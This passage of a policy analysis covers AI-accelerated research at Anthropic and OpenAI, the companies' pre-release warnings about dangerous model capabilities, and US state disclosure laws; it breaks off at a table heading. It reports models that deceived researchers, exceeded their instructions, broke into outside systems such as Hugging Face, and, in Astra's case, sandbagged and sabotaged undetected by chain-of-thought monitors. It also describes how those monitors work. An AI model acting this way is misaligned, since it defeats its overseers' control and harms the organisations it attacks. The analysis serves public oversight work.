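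In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. An AI system can write long code where a person would have written something short, and extra code may go into useful tools that nobody would otherwise have built but that do little for the next model. METR still argues in a note, based on this figure, that AI plausibly makes Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, which is a large effect but far less than eightfold.

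Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company expects the real gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR's research has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked how much research could accelerate before AI had automated all of it.

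Anthropic tests every new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The results are good evidence that Claude now beats people at a narrow task with a fixed goal and automatic scoring.

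Choosing the goal is harder, and Anthropic has tried to measure a small part of it. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether Claude's or the researcher's next step was better. Mythos Preview's step was judged better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of the previous November.

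The 64% result shows improvement between models on the same set of problems. It doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments at which the person had chosen badly. In 127 other moments, where the person's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents more freedom to work on an open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer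 cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's September account is easier to misread. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, a Fortune article (Kahn, 2026), presented the headline figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday as more than three days of research *output* for every day that human researchers work. OpenAI had measured running time, converted into eight-hour days. An agent that spends a night on a useless experiment adds as much to the total as one that finds an improvement.

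Several of the other figures also measure inputs. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000 worth. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company notes that its computing power had also grown a great deal.

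Success rates are a better measure of what the agents achieve. They generally rose between January and July, but humans intervened in over half of the longer successful tasks, which is the best evidence in OpenAI's account that its agents still depended on steering. These data also have weaknesses, since an AI system graded the tasks and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain outcomes.

OpenAI measured the volume of text that agents wrote, so the minimal share of high-level planning could understate the agents' influence. A decision about what to try next may take one sentence, even if the code to try it runs to thousands of lines.

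OpenAI defines its "automated research intern" as a system that works under human direction. FutureSearch was forecasting whether a lab would reach a similar milestone, which required an "autonomous" system. Because of the ambiguity, it still gave an estimate of only 43% after OpenAI's announcement. Even when a company names a milestone in advance and declares that it has reached it, outsiders can disagree.

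### Why more work does not mean proportionally faster progress

OpenAI describes research as a chain of steps in which somebody has to think of an improvement, build a way to measure it, write the software to test it at scale, catch the bugs and fit the successful ideas into a full training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. As AI takes over the easier steps, the company's progress depends more and more on the steps it cannot automate and on how many chips it has for experiments.

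Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a job spends a share *p* of its time on work that becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose that writing code took half of a research team's time and is now eight times faster. The team gets about 1.8 times faster. Even if writing code took no time, the team would be only twice as fast, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. Anthropic has already run into this limit. Its engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and its staff have more ideas than the company can pursue.

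The obvious objection to Anthropic's optimism is that choosing the right problem matters most, and people still do most of the choosing. The company replies that breakthroughs are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the work Claude does best. Even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, each researcher can direct far more work than before.

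It would take a measure of progress itself to settle this, rather than more figures on code or effort.

### The November estimates

METR attempted such a measurement at Anthropic between August and October 2026. The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff, and that METR accepts no payment for such work.

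METR relied in part on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the new pace at 1.9 times the old one (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

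Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmark results are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

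Estimating how much of the acceleration comes from AI is harder still. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers cannot check much of this reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

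Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined METR's two numbers in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, an AI Futures Project forecast, and concluded that AI alone had sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its historical rate. (Taking 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale gives 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They inferred the 1.7 figure from METR's estimate, so the two aren't independent evidence.

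The evidence makes it plausible that Anthropic crossed its threshold but does not establish it. Cotra thinks it did. The measured rate is close to double, METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.7 is compatible with her view, because the policy requires only that a doubling be plausibly and substantially due to automation, not that AI account for all of it. But an estimate of 1.4 would fall well short, and progress on well-specified tasks may exaggerate progress on messier ones.

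### A change without a date

A company can sometimes name the day a model first broke into a particular system, but it cannot name the day the rate of progress changed, because a rate can only be measured over a period. It needs results from several models to tell a lasting change from one unusually good release, and by the time it has them, the change is months old.

The estimates for Anthropic rose gradually. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 or more about six weeks before he wrote, and that a later card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7. Including recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. He also observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The internal models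 rule out that explanation, but outsiders don't have access to them.

Small errors in such an estimate lead to long delays. Suppose a company's rate of progress rises steadily from 1.5 to 2.5 times normal over a year, passing 2 at the halfway point. Suppose also that its estimate could be off by 0.3 in either direction, which is a narrower range than METR's confidence interval. If the estimate is too low by 0.3, the company will recognize the crossing three to four months late, and if it is too high by 0.3, the company will announce the crossing that much too early.

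One could defend several dates for when Anthropic crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed what it calls the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. In mid-August, Anthropic published a document saying that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

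By early November, Anthropic had written in its stock-market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra was arguing that it already had. The earliest and latest of these dates are nearly four months apart, and no single event in between would have made it clear to the company that it should give notice that day.

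## What happened when companies announced dangerous capabilities before release?

Between June 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned the public about dangerous abilities in models they had not yet released. Both did so voluntarily and chose what to reveal and when. The cases can therefore show whether giving notice is practical, but they are much weaker evidence of what a company would do if it preferred to keep quiet.

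### The biology warning of June 2025

On June 18, 2025, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold for biology. A model at that level could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI did not name a model or a date. Its reasoning model o3, already on sale, was still below the threshold.

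The post described in some detail how OpenAI was training its models to refuse dangerous requests, running filters that blocked suspicious answers, and paying experts to try to get past both. OpenAI withheld details that could help people evade these safeguards. It also conceded that its assessments relied on hard-to-test assumptions about how people make biological weapons. The company told Axios that its defences would have to reach "near perfection", as reported in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

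A month earlier, Anthropic had activated extra precautions against biological and nuclear misuse, but it announced them when it released Claude 4. OpenAI gave notice before any of its models had crossed the threshold and invited government researchers and non-profits to a biodefence meeting in July. That gave specialists some time to prepare. The notice was also easy to give, because a forecast about future models doesn't commit a company to a finding about any particular one.

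### Mythos leaked before Anthropic announced it

The public first heard of Claude Mythos Preview on March 26, 2026, when Anthropic's staff had been using it for 30 days. Anthropic had not planned for the news to come out that day. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store. Its blog software made uploaded files public by default, which exposed close to 3,000 unpublished files. Two outside security researchers had found the draft among them.

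The draft described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could fix them. After Fortune, which broke the story, contacted Anthropic, the company closed the data store and blamed "human error". It confirmed that it was testing a new model with selected customers and called the model a "step change". Its spokesperson was much milder than the draft about cybersecurity, mentioning it as one of three areas of improvement, alongside reasoning and coding.

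Anthropic made its official announcement 12 days later. The leak may have affected the timing, but the draft already contained the main plan, which was to give defenders access first so they could strengthen their software. Because of the leak, investors read a journalist's summary of an unfinished document before Anthropic had published any evidence or offered security companies a public explanation.

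Shares in those security companies fell the next day. ShareCompare (2026) reported that by mid-afternoon in London, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler were each down between 5% and 6%, and Tenable was down 8.3%. Analysts at the bank Berenberg expected only incremental advances and pointed out that Claude already had tools for finding flaws in code. These prices cover part of one trading day, and the falls have at least two possible explanations. Investors may have expected more attacks, or they may have worried that Claude would compete with the companies' products.

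### Restricted access and private briefings

On April 7, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the public a fuller account. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

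Anthropic gave access only to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose shares had fallen in March, were also launch partners. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use, and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

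Anthropic described only flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many of the unfixed flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can check that it produces the same hash. This let the company prove later what it had known in April without revealing the flaws to attackers.

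Anthropic had announced an ability, not the crossing of a threshold. It stated in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model, and it still judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. It also concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. A rule that required notice only when a model crossed one of the company's own thresholds might not have required this announcement. Anthropic's February risk report had not covered Mythos Preview, since the most capable model it discussed was the older Claude Opus 4.6.

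The US government responded on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to the Treasury to make sure they knew about the risks and were protecting their systems. Many of the executives were already in Washington for another meeting. The press learned of the briefing from unnamed sources two days later. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett then confirmed it on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

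*A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, reports that the chief executives of five systemically important banks attended the private briefing. Thousands of smaller banks use much of the same software and had only the public announcement. They learned from it that software they depended on had a large number of unknown flaws and that fixes were on the way. They would not have had even this information if Anthropic had spoken only to officials.

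Some software developers welcomed the restrictions. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's argument that the industry needed time to prepare. The restrictions were fairly short-lived. Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June, and in October it opened its advanced security tools to a wider group of professionals, who could apply for one of three levels of access.

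The notice came too late for dangers that arose during internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the model's most worrying behaviour appeared during monitored internal use, after the model had passed Anthropic's 24-hour review. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. By the time the public could read about them, Anthropic had moved on to a version it considered greatly improved.

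### Astra, from first suspicion to release

OpenAI's notice about Astra is the closest anyone has come to what Ball and Kokotajlo proposed in 2024. OpenAI found that an internal model might have reached a threshold in the company's framework, and it told the public almost immediately.

People who followed AI already knew that Astra existed. Five days before the warning, OpenAI had announced that the model had solved ten long-standing mathematics problems for about $2,000 each, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). The company was already tightening its security. On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code during training, then restored it with much stricter limits.

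On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, which roughly means the ability to break into well-defended systems without human help. It published that conclusion on August 7. The company also announced that it had paused some of its work on Astra and that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test the model. The post contained no test scores or release date and did not identify the paused work. Someone defending a company's network could learn that a much stronger hacking tool might be coming, but not how soon or which systems it was best at attacking.

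OpenAI gave the story to Axios first. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official as saying that the company "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". The official did not say whether OpenAI had shared its test results or whether the administration heard before the press did. The administration was still working out how to evaluate models before release, and had briefed some companies on a framework that week.

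Axios wrote that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but withdrew that promise in February 2026. It argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on.

The notice about Astra reached Congress amid security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Lawmakers were stepping up their efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after those incidents, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Nobody can say how much the notice added to the pressure for a bill, because the incidents alone would have alarmed legislators.

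On August 18, OpenAI described what it had changed. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned run and many other jobs involving Astra were still on hold. New monitoring systems inspected the models' internal activity and escalated anything suspicious. Staff were expected to stop any activity that triggered a top-priority alarm unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

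OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold, and this time it published evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Specialists also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. It escaped the browser's protective sandbox to run commands on the computer, and it gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

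In the same post that confirmed the danger, OpenAI disclosed that it had restarted its large training run four days earlier, on August 28. The company said the new safety requirements were in place by then, but nobody outside it had a chance to question that judgement before the restart.

OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that the group included the US government, but OpenAI would not name the other organisations. The company also warned ordinary customers that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin explains in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the same abilities could help defenders fix serious weaknesses or make attackers more effective.

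OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first notice. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, added a finding missing from the earlier posts, that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous best model. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, and Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI had seen this mainly when it instructed the model to hide, and it found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

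The public learned from The Information, a technology news site, that Astra had a new architecture. Some safety researchers worried that it would make models harder to control. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded by promising more details about the architecture later. He thought that monitoring might become more difficult, but for reasons unrelated to the design. Even in the most open of these cases, the early notices described what the model could do to other people's computers but not how well OpenAI could supervise it.

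### Where the computing power went

Three days after the release, OpenAI published figures on how its restrictions had affected its research. In the week after August 7, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. That increase offset about 85% of the fall.

A 17.2% rise can nearly cancel a 59.2% fall because the other models started from a larger share. If *A* is the computing power that Astra-class models had before the restrictions and *B* is what all the others had, then

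0.172 × *B* ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*

so *B* was about 2.9 times *A*. Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only about 2%. The figures cover the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, not everything its chips were doing.

OpenAI took this as evidence that computing power is flexible and gets put to other uses when a company restricts one model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats the figures as a test of how much such a limit can accomplish at a company that was keen for it to succeed. The restriction may have worked as a safety measure, since it moved work away from the model that OpenAI considered most dangerous, but it did much less to slow the company's research as a whole. Readers of the August 7 notice could easily have assumed that OpenAI was slowing all of its research,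 and the figures that corrected this came out a month later.

### What it cost to speak

OpenAI publicly announced its internal conclusion less than a day after reaching it. It didn't have to reveal its training methods or test questions, and it still released the model within a month. Anthropic published a long system card for a model that most people could not use. So a company can quickly tell the public about a dangerous capability before release without giving up the product.

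It is harder to tell how much the announcement itself delayed Astra. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the model was late partly "because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and partly because the company took extra time over safety. The two-week training pause was a response to the break-in. The later restrictions followed from OpenAI's framework and would have applied even without a notice. Publishing a few hundred words on August 7 probably added little to the delay, but there is no comparable model that OpenAI handled the same way without telling the public.

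Both companies also stood to gain commercially from their announcements. Forlini reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive security tools as a critical source of revenue, and Anthropic planned to charge the Glasswing partners once their free credits ran out. A model that finds software flaws is dangerous, but banks and software companies also want to buy it, and they can learn about it from an announcement. A company has less reason to volunteer a finding that won't attract customers, such as evidence that a model deceives its developers. These cases also don't show how often developers made similar findings and said nothing.

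### When the public learned another way

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini reports that another, which OpenAI had not released, also played a key role. People outside OpenAI learned that this second model existed because of its part in the attack. By September 1, OpenAI had deactivated it but still had not named it publicly.

A duty to give notice might not have changed this. OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week later. It later described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical, so it had not given the unnamed model that designation. A rule that required notice only at Critical would have produced no warning about a model that later took part in a real attack. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its products as part of the test, and Hugging Face would not have learned that from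 a description of the model's abilities.

In a similar case, Meta disclosed in early August that a model still in development had hacked into another organisation's system. An independent testing company had set up the test incorrectly, which let the model reach the internet. Here too, the public learned something about what an unreleased model could do after an incident.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was different because nothing had gone wrong outside the company. OpenAI had planned to release the model, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October, and expected it to handle more complex work with less human help. On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the cancellation later that day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety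 systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers during testing.

The public learned from a newspaper that OpenAI had found serious problems in a model more capable than anything it sold, though OpenAI may have intended to announce this itself, and Jain answered the press openly once the story was out. A notice limited to capability thresholds might not have covered these problems. OpenAI had already announced that Astra was a Critical model, and the new findings were about how its successor behaved rather than any new threshold it had reached.

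## What do laws and company policies already require the public to be told?

When OpenAI warned the public about Astra in August 2026, the only state law on frontier AI in force was California's, which did not require the warning. Similar laws in New York and Illinois start to apply in January 2027. All three laws require developers to publish their safety rules and report on the models they release, but information about unreleased models goes to state officials, who must keep it confidential. The closest thing to a duty to notify the public is a promise in Anthropic's policy, which the company can withdraw.

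### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not anyone outside the company can use them. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

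A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, tests models against them, and manages the risks of using models internally. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The public can therefore read what a company plans to do when a model crosses a threshold, but can't learn from the framework whether one has.

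The law requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating it. The developer therefore does not have to publish these summaries for a model that only employees and outside testers use, however dangerous the model is.

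Anthropic gave partners Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, so they could secure their own software. That looks like deployment, so the law probably required a public report by then, but it did not require one during the previous six weeks, when staff were already using the model. OpenAI's report on Astra was due by the model's release on September 3, almost four weeks after the company's voluntary notice. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so the law might never have required a report on it.

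California law requires large developers to tell state officials more than they must tell the public. If a large developer assesses whether using its own models internally could lead to a catastrophe, it must send a summary of the findings to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. Crossing a threshold does not bring the date forward. The Office may show the summaries only to staff with "a specific need to know", and they are exempt from the state's public records law. The state may pass reports of safety incidents to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the law gives no such permission for the internal-use summaries.

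Some information need not reach even the state. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
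- evade the control of its developer or user.

Automated AI research is not on the law's list of outcomes. A company might still report such research if it thought the research could lead to one of those outcomes, but the law does not require a company to tell anyone how much of its research AI is doing. The revenue test leaves another gap, because a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing and keeps all its models internal could fall below $500 million and would then not have to send the state any summaries.

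Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These reports are confidential too. A dangerous capability does not by itself count as an incident. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, and the fourth involves a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

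California's constitution requires legislators to justify any limit on public access to government records. Their only stated reason for keeping incident reports, employee reports and internal-use assessments secret was that the information "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack but a weaker one to withhold the bare fact that a model has reached a threshold, especially as legislators wrote in the law's opening findings that public trust would benefit from more information about frontier capabilities. Legislators may have considered a more open rule. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) outlines the August 2025 draft and lists a provision on "Internal use assessment publication" where the final law has the confidential summaries.

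SB 53 restricts what companies can claim about their frontier models, including internal ones. They may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from these models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer could lawfully say nothing about an internal model that it believed capable of a catastrophic cyberattack, but it would risk a penalty if it announced that none of its models could carry one out. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

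### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* was not yet in force in early December 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that amendments brought it closer to California's law and delayed enforcement until January 2027. Like California's law, the RAISE Act requires a public framework, reports when models are released, and confidential summaries of risk from internal use. The summaries go to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The act does not require a public statement when a model crosses a threshold internally.

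New York's regulator will have somewhat more power than California's. Companies will need its approval to report on any schedule other than every three months, and it can pass the summaries to other government bodies. It may also "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. Read broadly, this could let the regulator require public notice without a new law. But the act's examples are narrower, such as information following a safety incident, and a company could argue that legislators didn't intend the power to extend to public notice.

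The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, keeps the confidential summaries and adds an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to require independent audits of large AI developers. From 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the company will check each year whether the company has substantially complied with its duties, including the duty to send those summaries. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

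The public could therefore learn from an auditor that a company had broken its own rules on internal models. But the news could be more than a year old, and the auditor only has to judge whether the company followed its procedures, not whether a model is dangerous.

OpenAI wants Congress to base a federal law on these three state laws and have it replace state rules on the same risks. Its blueprint would have outside assessors examine "highly capable internal deployments", but their findings would go to CAISI. The blueprint also describes incident reports as covering "deployed models", whereas all three state laws cover incidents involving internal use. If Congress copied that wording and read "deployed" as the states do, officials would learn less about internal models than they do under state law.

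### The European Union

Developers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with its AI Act. The IAPS guide to risk reporting lists the code, along with SB 53 and RAISE, as a framework that requires reports on the risks of internal use. Under the code, the full reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, while the public gets summaries.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its safety framework, shows how one company applies the Code. OpenAI puts the results for each model in a Model Report, which it updates if it has reason to think its earlier judgement of the risk no longer holds, for instance because the model has become more capable or OpenAI's own systems now rely on it in riskier ways. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides at least every six months whether the report needs an update. It can skip an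 update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. None of these steps includes a public announcement that an internal model has reached a new level of risk.

### Washington

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that it covers protections against AI gaining unintended access to systems, and that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The reported terms do not commit companies to telling the public anything about unreleased models, since a company can hire an independent auditor and keep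 the findings to itself. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) also notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

The government's review process for new frontier models, which Trump set up by executive order in June, is also voluntary. Reports under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the bill introduced that month with an explicit trigger for internal models, would go to the government.

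Investors have a stronger claim to information than the general public. A company that sells shares on the stock market has to describe its material risks, and Anthropic warned about its threshold for automated research in its listing filing, which anyone can read. But these rules exist to protect people buying shares, and a company that raises money privately does not have to publish such a document.

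### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 goes further than any of the state laws. The company promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its released models and some internal ones. Anthropic includes an internal model if it has determined that the model could pose risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or from automated research, and that these risks "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. It automatically includes any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The reports must also discuss whether the company believes it has crossed its thresholds.

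Anthropic promises that, between reports, it will publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that it has such an internal model, unless it has already publicly analysed a model with comparable risks. This is close to the notice Ball and Kokotajlo wanted but has several gaps.

The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, which may be well after the model first has the capability. The model must be in internal use, so one that is still being tested doesn't count. The promise covers only risks from misalignment and automated research. An internal model that could help design a new biological weapon would not trigger it unless the model also posed one of those risks. Hacking ability alone would not trigger it either, although that was the main reason Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

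Anthropic could also cross its threshold for automated research gradually, without any single model being much riskier than the last. The public might then not learn of the crossing until the next regular report. Each report can omit events from the 30 days before its publication, so a report published on July 1 could leave out a crossing on June 2. If the next report came six months later, the public would learn of the crossing about seven months after it happened.

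Anthropic says it will try to minimize redactions. Its reasons for redacting "include but are not limited to" legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy, whereas SB 53 allows redactions only for specified purposes. Anthropic will disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason. If a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the redactions are too heavy for readers to judge the risk themselves, at least one outside reviewer must see the full report and comment publicly.

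All of this is voluntary. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can propose a change, and the board can approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has to publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the public might get no advance warning before the promise is dropped. The company already revised its rules on these extra analyses in May, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026).

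California probably could not enforce Anthropic's 30-day promise. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its published framework, but Anthropic says it meets its legal duties through separate documents. Unless one of those documents repeats the promise, missing the deadline would not by itself break the law.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework under SB 53, so California can penalise the company for not following it. But in it OpenAI promises the public less about internal models. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", internal ones that might circumvent oversight. OpenAI publishes the details of its assessments "when a model launches". The framework's highest level for cyberattacks is almost word for word the Critical threshold that Astra met, but the framework does not require a public statement before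 release when a model reaches that level. OpenAI's notice in August went beyond what this framework and California's law require.

SB 53 would not require Google to publish anything like its Gemini 4 Argon model card for a stronger model that it used only internally.

Any of these companies could make a promise of public notice more binding without a new law. If a large developer wrote the promise into its SB 53 framework and then broke it, California's attorney general could seek a penalty. The developer could still remove the promise later, but it would have to publish and justify the change.

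### Who hears what, and when

| Instrument | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Public or confidential | Force |
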